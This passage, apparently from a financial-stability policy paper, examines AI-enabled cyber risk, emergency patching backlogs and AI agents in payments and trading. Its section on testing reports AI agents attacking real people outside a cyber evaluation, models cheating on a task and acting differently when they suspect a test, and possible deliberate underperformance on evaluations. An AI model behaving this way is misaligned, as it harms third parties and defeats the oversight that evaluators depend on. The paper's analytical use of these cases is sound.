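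The committee also can't assume that evidence from tests will always be available. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations acted against real people outside the test. It tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The pause was sensible, but it limited testing by the government's main tester during a period of fast progress. Axios reports that the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing were making it hard for evaluators generally to keep up.

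### When a model suspects a test

A test is most useful if the model behaves as it would elsewhere, and that has become harder to assume. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test it covers, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

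A model can suspect a test without behaving any differently, so the 96% alone does not show that the results are wrong. During safety audits, Anthropic's reviewers used tools that examine a model's internal workings to look for cases in which awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they found this in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers cannot correct a score without knowing in which direction it is off.

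A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs on a task designed to tempt it to do so. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions included one extra line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. It measured honesty, not skill at hacking.

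A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested, but a model that fails may have held back, and the testers might not be able to tell. Such suspicion therefore weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. None of this evidence shows that models have deliberately failed AISI's cyber tests, but the FPC would need some reason to rule that out before lowering its assessment of the risk because a new model had scored badly.

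A model's conduct is harder to judge than its ability, because a model can also behave worse when it believes it is only being tested. In the incident that led AISI to pause its testing, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that testers take such behaviour seriously even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A criminal who directs a model is mainly interested in its ability, but a bank that gives an AI agent access to its own systems also has to know what the agent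 will do when nobody has told it that the situation is real.

### What firms say about the risk

The FPC can also gather evidence without any AI expertise by asking firms what worries them. The Bank of England has run its Systemic Risk Survey twice a year since 2009, apart from a pause during the pandemic. Most respondents are executives in charge of risk or treasury at banks, insurers, investment funds and some large companies outside finance. The Bank's *Systemic Risk Survey Results* (2026) covers the first half of the year, when 57 firms took part, a response rate of 66%.

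Each firm listed, in its own words, the five risks it thought would have the greatest impact on the UK financial system. Bank staff then sorted the answers into categories. Cyber attack appeared in the top five for 82% of firms, and 26% put it first. Only geopolitical risk came higher, with 95% of firms listing it and 46% putting it first. Cyber attack also ranked second both among the risks firms would find hardest to manage and among those they thought most likely to happen. Even so, 93% were fairly or very confident in the stability of the financial system over the next three years.

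The survey covers 57 firms, so each accounts for nearly two percentage points and small changes mean little. The share naming cyber attack has fallen by about two points since the previous survey, which could reflect a single firm's answer or a different mix of respondents. The survey also counts a small insurer as much as a large bank.

The survey measures perceived risk, not what AI models can do. In the second half of 2022, 74% of firms named cyber attack among their top five risks, and the share stayed between 70% and 85% in every round up to early 2026. Over three of those years, a horizon that doubled every four months would have grown about 500-fold. The survey could hardly have registered such a change, because most firms already had cyber attack in their top five and had no way to show that they expected attacks to get much worse. The ranking is also relative, so cyber attack can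 drop a place when a war makes geopolitical risk look worse, even if it is no less dangerous than before.

The Bank collected the answers between 19 January and 16 February 2026, before AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. The survey therefore can't show whether that result would have changed the respondents' minds.

The share of firms naming AI as a risk in the survey rose from 20% to 32% in six months, after only 7% in the second half of 2023. The Bank highlights concerns about high share prices for AI companies and job losses leading to high unemployment, not hacking. Staff put each answer in only one category, so a firm that wrote about cyber attacks using AI would have counted under either AI or cyber attack, but not both, and the AI figure therefore doesn't reliably measure concern about such attacks. The Bank and the FCA asked about AI more directly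 in an earlier survey, in 2024, and respondents rated cyber security as the greatest systemic risk connected with its use.

Perceptions are still worth collecting. Risk managers know things that AISI does not, such as how old their firms' systems are and how long their firms take to install a fix. Perceived risk can also rise or fall for good reasons while the models stay the same, for example if a firm improves its defences or discovers how much it depends on one supplier. The FPC thinks an operational incident is most likely to cause instability through a loss of confidence, so firms' beliefs about an attack could affect how far the damage spreads, even if the firms are wrong about the technology.

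## Three scenarios for AI-enabled cyber attacks and emergency patching

In its July 2026 Financial Stability Report, the FPC described three scenarios and the conditions that would lead to each. It didn't give probabilities, because it can't estimate the likelihood of a systemic cyber attack from tests of AI models and surveys of firms. In all three scenarios, firms have to patch software faster and more often, and a patch can itself cause an outage.

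### The balance between attack and defence

Banks and attackers can both use a model that finds flaws in a bank's software. The Governor told MPs in July that the question was whether defences could get stronger before attackers did, and that this was becoming "much more challenging" (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). In the Bank of England's July report, the FPC named three factors that would decide the outcome: how much further the models improve, how quickly they reach malicious actors, and how quickly firms change the way they find and fix flaws.

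How models improve matters as much as how much they improve. An attacker has to find and exploit a weakness, but a defender has to confirm that it is real, decide how urgent it is, test a repair and install it without breaking anything else. If models get better at the attacker's tasks sooner than at the defender's, attackers gain even though both sides have the same tools. The FPC added that an attacker needs only one overlooked weakness, while a defender has to deal with a much wider set, including those in suppliers' products.

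This asymmetry is real, but defenders have advantages that reduce it. A bank may still catch an intruder who gets in, and it can scan its own code openly and as often as it likes. A repair also removes the flaw for every attacker at once. If a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, a defender with a head start could remove most of them before attackers have equally good models. The work would never finish, because programmers keep adding code with new flaws.

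The length of that head start depends on how quickly the models spread. Nathanaël Benjamin, the Bank's executive director for financial stability strategy, told the Treasury Committee that defenders typically get new capabilities before attackers, which gives them time to find their own weaknesses and prepare for faster patching. In July, developers kept the parameters of the most capable models secret, and either limited access to trusted users or relied on safeguards to block harmful requests. The models were also expensive to run at scale. The FPC expected these barriers to delay misuse but not prevent it. Attackers could get round a model's safeguards, take over a trusted customer's account or steal the model itself, and running costs have been falling.

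Open-weight models could shorten the head start further. The FPC cited evidence from AISI that they may be only four to eight months behind the best closed models, and that users can often remove their safeguards easily. On that estimate, an open-weight model to match Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April 2026, would appear between August and December that year, leaving little time for a bank that still has to replace an old payments system. The estimate describes general ability, so the gap in hacking skill could be longer or shorter. Open-weight models are also cheaper to run, and the FPC warned that they might become dangerous before they fully catch up.

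The FPC and the regulators can most directly influence how firms adapt. Firms need more than access to a good model, because delays from manual steps matter more when attackers move faster. On 2 September, the FCA published observations from its talks with firms, which the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026) summarises. The firms had seen improvements in finding and analysing flaws, but how well a model worked depended a good deal on the controls and processes around it. In November, UK regulators were still warning that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

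### Three ways events could unfold

The best case requires that frontier AI does not rapidly gain new offensive skills, that existing ones spread slowly, and that defenders adapt fast enough. Large firms, key suppliers and important open-source projects then find and fix weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them at scale, and the backlog of unfixed flaws stays broadly stable. Cyber incidents still happen, and some may leave companies outside finance less able to repay loans, but the effect on banks is small.

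This is the best of the three scenarios, but it is no improvement on the years before frontier AI. Firms would be patching continuously, and some patches would cause outages. For years, firms would divert money and staff from new products to defence. Many might also come to rely on the same few AI developers to find and repair their software flaws, which would add the kind of shared dependency that worries the FPC elsewhere.

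Disruption through shared suppliers could happen even if the largest banks are well defended. In this scenario, AI models improve but still cannot reliably attack well-defended targets at scale without human help. Large firms and major suppliers strengthen their defences, while smaller firms and less established suppliers fall behind. Attackers then break into a small company that manages computer systems for, say, thirty building societies and small insurers. All thirty lose the same service on the same day, even though none has a large patching backlog of its own.

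Even a failed attack could cause disruption. The supplier might shut the service down as a precaution, or its clients might all struggle to patch and reconnect their systems at the same time. Problems in telecoms or energy could spread to finance in a similar way. In this scenario, the FPC is concerned about smaller suppliers as well as the largest ones, and that concern has since widened. Bailey, writing to G20 ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board, urged firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

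In the worst case, AI models rapidly get better at cyber attacks, attackers gain access to them quickly, and firms adapt slowly. Attackers might get the models through a leak or from open-weight developers. The number of known but unfixed flaws then rises sharply, including in software that many financial firms share. Because more flaws stay open for longer, attackers have a better chance of using the same one against several firms at once. Firms may rush out emergency patches before testing them, and suppliers may not have enough staff to help every client in the same week.

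Disruption could then spread to payments, trading, clearing and settlement, and people could lose confidence in the financial system if nobody knew how far the damage went. The FPC said that in the worst case the risk of a system-wide event would rise materially, but it did not predict that one would happen.

The scenarios leave out many possibilities. If each of the three factors can go well or badly, there are eight combinations, and the FPC's best and worst cases are the two in which all three go well or all three go badly. The FPC did not describe a case in which models improve and spread very fast but firms keep up, or one in which progress stalls and firms stop investing in repairs as a result. Three scenarios are easier to plan for than eight, but the actual outcome may not match any of them or fall between them.

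### How a repair can cause an outage

A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. In a bank, installing one is the last step in a long process, whereas on a phone it can be done by clicking a button.

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a piece of open-source code that a bank's payment system uses. The volunteers or company that maintain the code first have to confirm the flaw and write a fix. The bank then has to find out whether it uses the affected version, which can be difficult if the code is buried inside a product from another supplier. In a process called triage, staff work out which services depend on the code and how much harm an attacker could do, then decide which repairs come first. False alarms take up time that the same people need for real flaws.

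Next, a team has to test the patch on a copy of the system. A patch that works on its own may still slow down an older program that sends data to the patched system. The bank then has to schedule the installation, usually for a time when few customers are making payments, and be ready to restore the old version if something fails. Some old technology can't be patched, so the bank has to replace it or isolate it.

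Each of these steps takes time that an attacker could use, but cutting them short is also risky for the bank. Benjamin told MPs that internal IT disruption is a greater danger during an upgrade, even with no attacker involved. UK Finance (2026) warns of "change fatigue" and limits on testing as the time for repairs shrinks. A faulty security update caused the CrowdStrike outage in 2024, when firms were under no special pressure from AI.

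The FPC concluded in June that patching could "become a source of systemic operational risk", according to the Bank of England's Record. On 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote to the Treasury Committee's chair that a much larger flow of software vulnerabilities could create systemic risk even if nobody used them maliciously.

More changes clearly mean more chances to make a mistake, but it is a further claim that those mistakes could threaten the whole system. They could do so if many firms install the same faulty patch before anyone notices, or if several firms fail in the same few days. Emergency patching makes this more likely because everyone is responding to the same flaw at the same time. Firms could reduce the danger by installing a patch in stages, starting with less important systems, but their other systems would stay exposed in the meantime.

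AI may help with repairs too. A model can suggest a fix, write tests for it and look for other programs that depend on the same code. If that lowers the failure rate enough, firms could make many more changes without causing more outages. The FPC recognised that AI could shorten the time between finding and fixing a flaw, but expected the rate of errors to rise in every scenario.

### An illustrative backlog

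Suppose a bank learns of 300 flaws a month that it needs to fix. It fixes 120 in the first month and then, by hiring people and automating some of the work, fixes 20% more each month. Each fix is a separate change, and 1% of changes cause an outage. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any firm that at first fixes flaws more slowly than it learns of them.

| Month | New flaws | Fixed | Unfixed at end of month | Expected outages |
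|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 120 | 180 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 300 | 144 | 336 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 300 | 173 | 463 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 300 | 207 | 556 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 300 | 249 | 607 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 300 | 299 | 608 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 300 | 358 | 550 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 300 | 430 | 420 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 300 | 516 | 204 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 300 | 504 | 0 | 5.0 |

The backlog peaks at about 608 flaws after six months, although the bank improves every month. It begins to fall only once the bank fixes more than 300 flaws a month, and it disappears in the tenth month. In month five the backlog is about to start falling, but an observer might think the bank was falling behind because the backlog is more than three times its size in month one.

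Small differences in how fast the bank improves have a large effect on the backlog. If its monthly repairs grew by 10% instead of 20%, the backlog would peak at about 1,090 after ten months and take eighteen months to clear. The number of new flaws matters just as much. If the number of new flaws also grew by 20% a month, the bank would never catch up, and would have about 1,790 unfixed flaws after six months and 7,120 after a year. A bank improving at the same rate could therefore end up in the FPC's best case or its worst, depending on how quickly other people's models found flaws.

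Outages increase with the number of repairs. In the first month, the bank can expect 1.2 outages and, if failures are independent, has about a 30% chance of avoiding them entirely. By the sixth month, it can expect three, and that chance falls to 5%. This happens even though the failure rate stays at 1%, because the bank is making two and a half times as many changes. To keep outages at the original level, it would have to cut the failure rate to 0.4%. If haste instead doubled the rate to 2%, the bank could expect six outages in the sixth month.

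At a constant failure rate, the 3,000 fixes the bank needs over ten months will cause about 30 outages whether it makes them early or late, but delay leaves the flaws open for longer. Real firms combine many fixes in a single update, which reduces the number of changes but makes it harder to work out which fix went wrong. Most failures would be minor, but the FPC is worried about the few that affect a service other firms rely on.

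A simple count also gives every flaw equal weight. A bank with 600 trivial flaws is safer than one with a single serious flaw on a computer exposed to the internet. Good triage can therefore protect a bank whose backlog is still growing, if staff can tell which flaws attackers are likely to use.

### The evidence the FPC had in July

The committee based its case for a rising number of discovered flaws on a handful of organisations with early access to frontier models. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 bugs in a single month, about twenty times its usual rate. Palo Alto Networks, an American cyber security company, normally announces fewer than five software vulnerabilities a month, but its May 2026 update listed 26, covering 75 separate issues. Frontier models found most of these by scanning the company's code. Models also found old flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system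 designed for security, and in FFmpeg, a heavily tested open-source library.

The largest number came from Anthropic, which by 22 May had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 projects. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Human experts had confirmed only 467 of the 1,596 reported flaws. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* explains that Anthropic sent the other 1,129 without that check because maintainers had asked for them.

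All of this evidence comes from people who were looking for flaws in order to repair them. It does not show how often attackers found the same flaws. Mozilla's figure is encouraging because it counts repairs and shows that a well-organised developer can greatly increase them in a short time. But Mozilla was fixing its own program. A bank runs software from hundreds of suppliers and can't install a patch that a supplier has not written.

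Small open-source projects were already under pressure in May. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws, and maintainers had patched 75. Flaws this serious took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports, unless attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

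### How the backlog developed after July

Five months of further evidence allow a rough check on the scenarios. Anthropic's counts show the gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities most clearly. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list, records the number of patches in May, and Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard itself on 2 November.

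| Anthropic's findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one almost tripled because Anthropic reported between six and seven new flaws for every one that maintainers fixed. This looks like the early months of the illustrative backlog, and it is unclear whether the peak is near. A separate count by VulnCheck, a security firm, is less favourable still, with only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few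 Fixes* (2026).

Some of the unpatched reports will be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an independent check. But the error rate is probably low, because outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 94% as real. The firms' capacity to review candidates limits how quickly Anthropic can report the rest. Garrity of VulnCheck calculated in June that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at the early pace. Based on the figures for May to November, the remaining candidates would take more than four years, if the models found no more and every one were worth reporting.

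The backlog is less dangerous than its size suggests because most of these flaws are still secret. Anthropic explained in May that researchers, by convention, publish a flaw 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner, to give users time to update. Secrecy protects users only temporarily because other people with similar models can find the same flaws. Garrity expects this to happen with many of them and notes that some of the finders may be attackers. A patch also protects only the users who install it.

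Worldwide figures also support the FPC's claim that firms would have to patch far more in any scenario. By mid-November 2026, security organisations had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025, and VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any previous full year.

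Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, a share that had hardly changed. Because the total had doubled, this implies about 1,400 exploited flaws in less than eleven months of 2026, compared with at most about 700 in 2025. If AI had mainly been finding obscure flaws that attackers would ignore, the share should have fallen. It is also possible that attackers have not yet exploited the newest flaws, or that nobody has detected the attacks.

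The low share is a reason for a bank to put effort into triage. If 1.4% applied to the 608 unfixed flaws in the example, attackers would exploit only eight or nine of them. A bank that could identify those and fix them first would remove most of the immediate danger. But it can't reliably identify them in advance, because attackers choose which flaws to exploit and may change their choice when a new model makes a difficult flaw easy to exploit.

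### The PHP emergency

PHP is a programming language that runs on an estimated 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026, its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which researchers had found in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to build a working attack before website owners could install the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

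Five days later, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left unprotected, but there were no reports of the feared mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

This incident partly fits the best case, because researchers found the flaws before criminals were known to have used them, and the developers produced a fix. But the way the disruption spread looks more like the FPC's scenario about shared suppliers and software. One common component put a very large number of organisations at risk at the same time, and some of the disruption came from precautionary shutdowns. A few hours without a bank can do more harm than a few hours without the BBC's website, because a company may have to pay its staff that day. If several large banks had restricted their services in the same way, the precaution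 itself could have caused systemic harm.

Fast patching may explain the mild outcome, but attackers may also have found the flaws harder to exploit than people expected, or have got into systems quietly and not yet used their access. One emergency is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right. The weaknesses in widely used cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on 5 December may pose a harder problem, since replacing cryptography takes much longer than installing a patch.

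### Which scenario fits, and what would count against it

By early December, AISI's Zero Energy results suggested that models were rapidly gaining further offensive skills, contrary to one assumption of the best case. The worst case did not fit the evidence either, because big developers such as Mozilla and Microsoft were repairing flaws at record rates and nobody had reported a system-wide cyber event in finance. Conditions most closely matched the scenario with shared suppliers, in which models improve, the largest organisations have strong defences and small projects fall behind. However, the simultaneous disruption at many financial firms expected in that scenario had not occurred.

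That judgement would be more useful if the scenarios were defined more precisely. The best case requires defenders to adapt "quickly enough", but the FPC did not say how quickly that is, so readers are left to judge it afterwards by whether an attack succeeded. The backlog should stay "broadly stable" in one scenario and "rise sharply" in another, yet the FPC published no figure for its present size. Without probabilities, no single event can refute the set of three scenarios, since almost any outcome will resemble one of them.

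Scenarios can help people prepare for an event even if nobody can say how likely it is. The Bank's stress tests of bank capital are not forecasts either, but unlike the three scenarios, they include numbers, such as how far house prices fall, so anyone can compare a real recession with the imagined one. The FPC also went beyond preparation when it judged that the risk to financial stability had increased significantly. This is a claim about likelihood or damage, and the three scenarios alone can't support it.

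Some of the committee's statements can be tested. It predicts that more patching will raise the rate of errors in every scenario, which would be wrong if firms made many more changes and the share that failed did not rise. The Bank could ask large firms each quarter how many changes they made, how many caused an outage and how long they took to install critical patches. Comparing the installation time with the time attackers take to exploit a new flaw would show whether firms or attackers were faster. If the Bank said in advance which values belonged to which scenario, later evidence could contradict its view as well as support it.

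Asking firms for their general expectations is less informative. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that 88% of firms responding to a survey by the Bank and the FCA expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risk profile within two years. We would expect that answer under any of the three scenarios. The Bank plans to include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber and operational stress test, which should give better evidence about how quickly firms could restore services after an attack, but not about how likely an attack is.

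## AI agents in payments and trading

AI can also disrupt the financial system without an attack. An AI agent authorised to pay bills or sell bonds can do harm by making a mistake, or by correctly following its owner's instructions at the same time as thousands of other agents act in the same way. The FPC considers this less immediate than the cyber threat, and the Bank of England's July FSR describes some of these risks as more speculative. After the committee asked in March for more work, Bank staff began detailed studies of agentic payments, which an AI agent starts or carries out, and agentic trading, in which an agent buys and sells assets.

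### How much authority agents have

Many firms use agents, but very few give them broad autonomy. Business Quarter reports figures from the survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

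The categories overlap because a bank can have several kinds of agent. The figures are shares of firms, not of money, so the 2% could include a very large bank or only small firms. The survey supports the FPC's view that agents had a limited role in systemically important functions, but a committee would need to know the value of the payments and trades that agents handle.

In trading, firms mostly use the more autonomous systems for research, help with coding, and surveillance for market abuse. According to the July FSR, these systems are hard to predict and hard to test for markets in which economic relationships can change quickly. Some of the evidence comes from the industry. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank's Deputy Governor for financial stability, cites a practitioners' review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, a body made up of market participants.

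The FPC thinks firms may begin to rely on agents more directly for trading or portfolio decisions if the agents get better at core financial decisions and start to beat older models in tests. Even using AI only for research could make trading more uniform. If analysts at twenty funds ask the same model what a central bank's statement means, all twenty funds may place the same trade. A survey of autonomous trading would miss these trades because people placed them.

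### Who authorised the payment

So far, shoppers have mainly used agents for recommendations and made the payment themselves. Technology firms, payment systems and merchants are now working to automate the payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge", in Breeden's example, and the agent would choose and buy the groceries.

In an ordinary card payment, the customer approves a particular amount to a particular shop, whereas a customer using an agent approves an instruction and the agent picks the shop and price later. If the instruction was to keep the fridge stocked for £80 a week and the agent spends £75 on steak, the customer may reasonably say they didn't authorise that purchase. Breeden considers consent one of the biggest issues for regulation and industry standards, especially when a single approval covers many transactions.

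A bank can enforce part of an instruction mechanically. It could require the agent to present a signed mandate with a spending limit, a list of permitted kinds of shop and an expiry date, and refuse any payment outside those terms. This would stop a £5,000 payment but not the purchase of the steak. The bank would also need a trustworthy record of which system started the payment, whom it acted for and what authority it had. Different AI firms and payment systems are developing their own protocols for agents, and Breeden worries that these could become separate "walled gardens".

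Liability is harder to settle. If a fake website tricks an agent into paying a fraudster, the customer never saw the site, the bank received a valid instruction, and the agent's developer may say that the customer chose to rely on the agent. According to Business Quarter, the FPC found in its November assessment that accountability, liability and compensation were unresolved, and that some financial institutions had restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. Those restrictions limit fraud but could also protect a bank from competition.

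Liability for losses matters for financial stability because it determines who has a reason to prevent them. A developer that earns a fee on each purchase and pays nothing for fraud will tend to invest too little in security. Whether existing rules can correct this is partly for the Treasury to judge, and it plans to consult on how payment regulation should adapt.

### Uncertain models and certain payments

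The July FSR, citing the International Monetary Fund, notes that AI systems are probabilistic, while payment systems usually need predictable, deterministic outcomes. A language model may respond differently to the same request, but a payment system must treat the same valid instruction the same way every time, and everyone must agree afterwards on who owns the money.

Even a low error rate can produce many wrong payments. If agents made ten million payments a day and got 99.9% of them right, 10,000 would be wrong every day. Errors are more likely in tasks with several steps. An agent that books a holiday might make five linked purchases, and if each has a 99% chance of being right, all five will be right about 95% of the time. Otherwise, the customer may have paid for a hotel in one city and a flight to another, and will want some of the money back.

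The tension is easier to manage if the model stays outside the payment system. The agent can choose what to buy, while conventional software checks the mandate and moves the money. The payment is then as certain as before, but the agent can still choose wrongly. A faulty update could also cause every copy of a popular agent to make the same mistake on the same day.

### Cash for failed and reversed payments

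Reversed payments can leave a bank short of cash, because it may already have used the money it received. For example, a bank might expect £1 billion from agent-initiated purchases one afternoon and have £1 billion of its own payments to make, with £80 million to spare. If customers dispute 5% of the purchases and the bank must return the money immediately, its spare cash covers the £50 million. If a faulty agent causes disputes over 12%, the bank must return £120 million and is £40 million short. It then has to borrow or delay its own payments, and a delay could leave other banks short.

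The rules on timing matter as much as the error rate. If the bank had a week to return the money, it could easily raise the £40 million, but customers would have to wait for their refunds. The FPC wants payment systems to have liquidity arrangements for failed, disputed and reversed payments. This is sensible even though the amounts are still small, because the arrangements are cheaper to build in now than to add later. The Bank of England is leading a partnership to design the UK's next retail payments infrastructure and intends it to support payments by agents.

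Agents could also move deposits much faster than people do. A bank might have £20 billion of deposits, a quarter of them managed by agents instructed to find the best interest rate, and £4 billion of assets that it can sell quickly. If a rival raised its rate, most human savers would take months to notice, but the agents could move £5 billion in a day, more than the bank could raise by selling those assets. The agents would be working as intended, and savers would earn more. The bank could stop the outflow by raising its own rate, since agents would respond quickly to that too, but it would have hours to decide instead of weeks.

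The experimental evidence on payments is more encouraging. *From prompts to payments*, an article on managing cash in wholesale payment systems, describes simulations in which an AI agent acted as a bank's cash manager. It reports that the agent economised on cash much as existing liquidity-saving mechanisms do, completed a series of tasks quickly and coherently, and passed unusual or possibly fraudulent instructions to a person.

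A supervisor would want one bank's cash manager to be prudent, but the same prudence could cause trouble if every bank's agent shared it. A prudent agent may hold back a payment until money comes in. If all the banks' agents wait for one another, payments stop even though the system as a whole has enough cash. Human cash managers can create the same gridlock, so the useful experiment would compare a system of agents with a system of people.

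### How similar models could deepen a sell-off

Herding, in the strict sense, means that traders set aside their own information and copy others. Correlated behaviour is broader, because traders may also act alike when they use the same data, model or risk limits, even if none of them watches the others. Central bankers often call both herding, but an experiment can rule out copying without showing much about shared models.

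Suppose an inflation figure comes out higher than expected. Agents at many funds read it within seconds and, because they are built on similar models, conclude that gilts are overpriced. They all try to sell, dealers lower their bids, and the fall in prices triggers the funds' loss limits. Funds that have borrowed to buy gilts then face margin calls and have to sell more, whatever they now think of the inflation figure.

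A simple model shows how the number of similar funds affects the fall in a bond's price. In the model, every £1 billion of net sales lowers the price by 1%, and bad news initially lowers it by 2%. Each fund sells £50 million of bonds for every 1% fall in price. With ten funds, a 1% fall leads to £500 million of sales, which lower the price by a further 0.5% and lead to more sales. The total fall is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.05*n*), where *n* is the number of similar funds.

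| Similar funds | Further fall caused by each 1% fall | Total fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.25% | 2.7% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4% |
| 15 | 0.75% | 8% |
| 18 | 0.9% | 20% |

Each fund's rule stays the same from row to row and could look prudent to the firm's own supervisor. Going from ten similar funds to fifteen adds four percentage points to the fall, while going from fifteen to eighteen adds twelve more. With twenty, the selling would not stop until an investor with a different rule stepped in. A committee that watched the market during small shocks could therefore badly underestimate the effect of a large one if more funds had adopted the same model in the meantime.

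Prices would fall less if the funds used different models. If five other funds bought £50 million of bonds for every 1% fall, they would cancel out five of the sellers, and with fifteen sellers the price would fall by 4% instead of 8%. This protection can fail when agents sell faster than buyers can respond. A pension fund willing to buy at the lower price may need a day to decide, by which time the agents could have finished selling and some leveraged funds might have defaulted.

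Crowded trading is already a problem without AI. After the conflict in the Middle East began in 2026, hedge funds cut their net borrowing against gilts by 21%, or £19 billion, according to the Bank of England's March Record. A small number of them followed similar strategies in several countries. AI agents should therefore be compared with crowded human trading, and they would reduce the danger if they made funds' strategies more varied.

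### What experiments with artificial traders have found

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits* (2025), Hansen and Lee tested herding by replacing people with language models in classic laboratory experiments. In these experiments, traders take turns to buy, sell or do nothing. Each trader gets a private hint about an asset's value and can see the earlier trades.

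Suppose an asset is equally likely to be worth £100 or nothing, and each trader gets a hint that is right 70% of the time. The price starts at £50. The first trader gets a good hint and buys, and the price rises to £70 to reflect it. The second gets a bad hint. The two hints cancel out, so the asset is worth £50 on average, and the second trader should sell at £70. A trader who buys anyway because the price has been rising is herding.

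Hansen and Lee found that the models made more rational decisions than people had, relying mostly on private information instead of market trends. This suggests AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. But the models could also herd when explicitly instructed to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice, and they showed some human-like biases.

The result is good evidence against the fear that language models will simply chase the crowd. It is much less informative about correlated behaviour, because the experiment gives each trader a separate hint. If a hundred agents use the same model to read the same news report, they effectively share one hint, so they could all make the same trade even if each ignores the crowd and follows its own information.

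Trading algorithms can also coordinate without copying or communicating. Dou, Goldstein and Ji, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), built a model of a market with a few well-informed speculators, then replaced the speculators with algorithms that learned by trial and error. Although the algorithms were not programmed to collude and exchanged no messages, they learned to trade less aggressively than competitors would and earned higher profits than competition would allow.

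The algorithms came to avoid aggressive trading in two ways. In some markets, they learned to treat an unusual price as a sign that another algorithm had traded too aggressively, and responded by trading aggressively themselves, which made it unprofitable for any of them to start. In others, they tried aggressive trading, lost money because of random price moves, and wrongly gave it up for good. The second way requires no sophistication, so better models might avoid it while becoming more capable of the first.

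Collusion could affect financial stability without itself being a crash, because prices that reflect less information may adjust more abruptly when news eventually reaches the market. These algorithms were much simpler than language models, however. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the FPC, warned in November 2026 that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity provision (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). In *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Hall had already discussed how firms' AI models could create risks to financial stability.

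### The Bank's own tests

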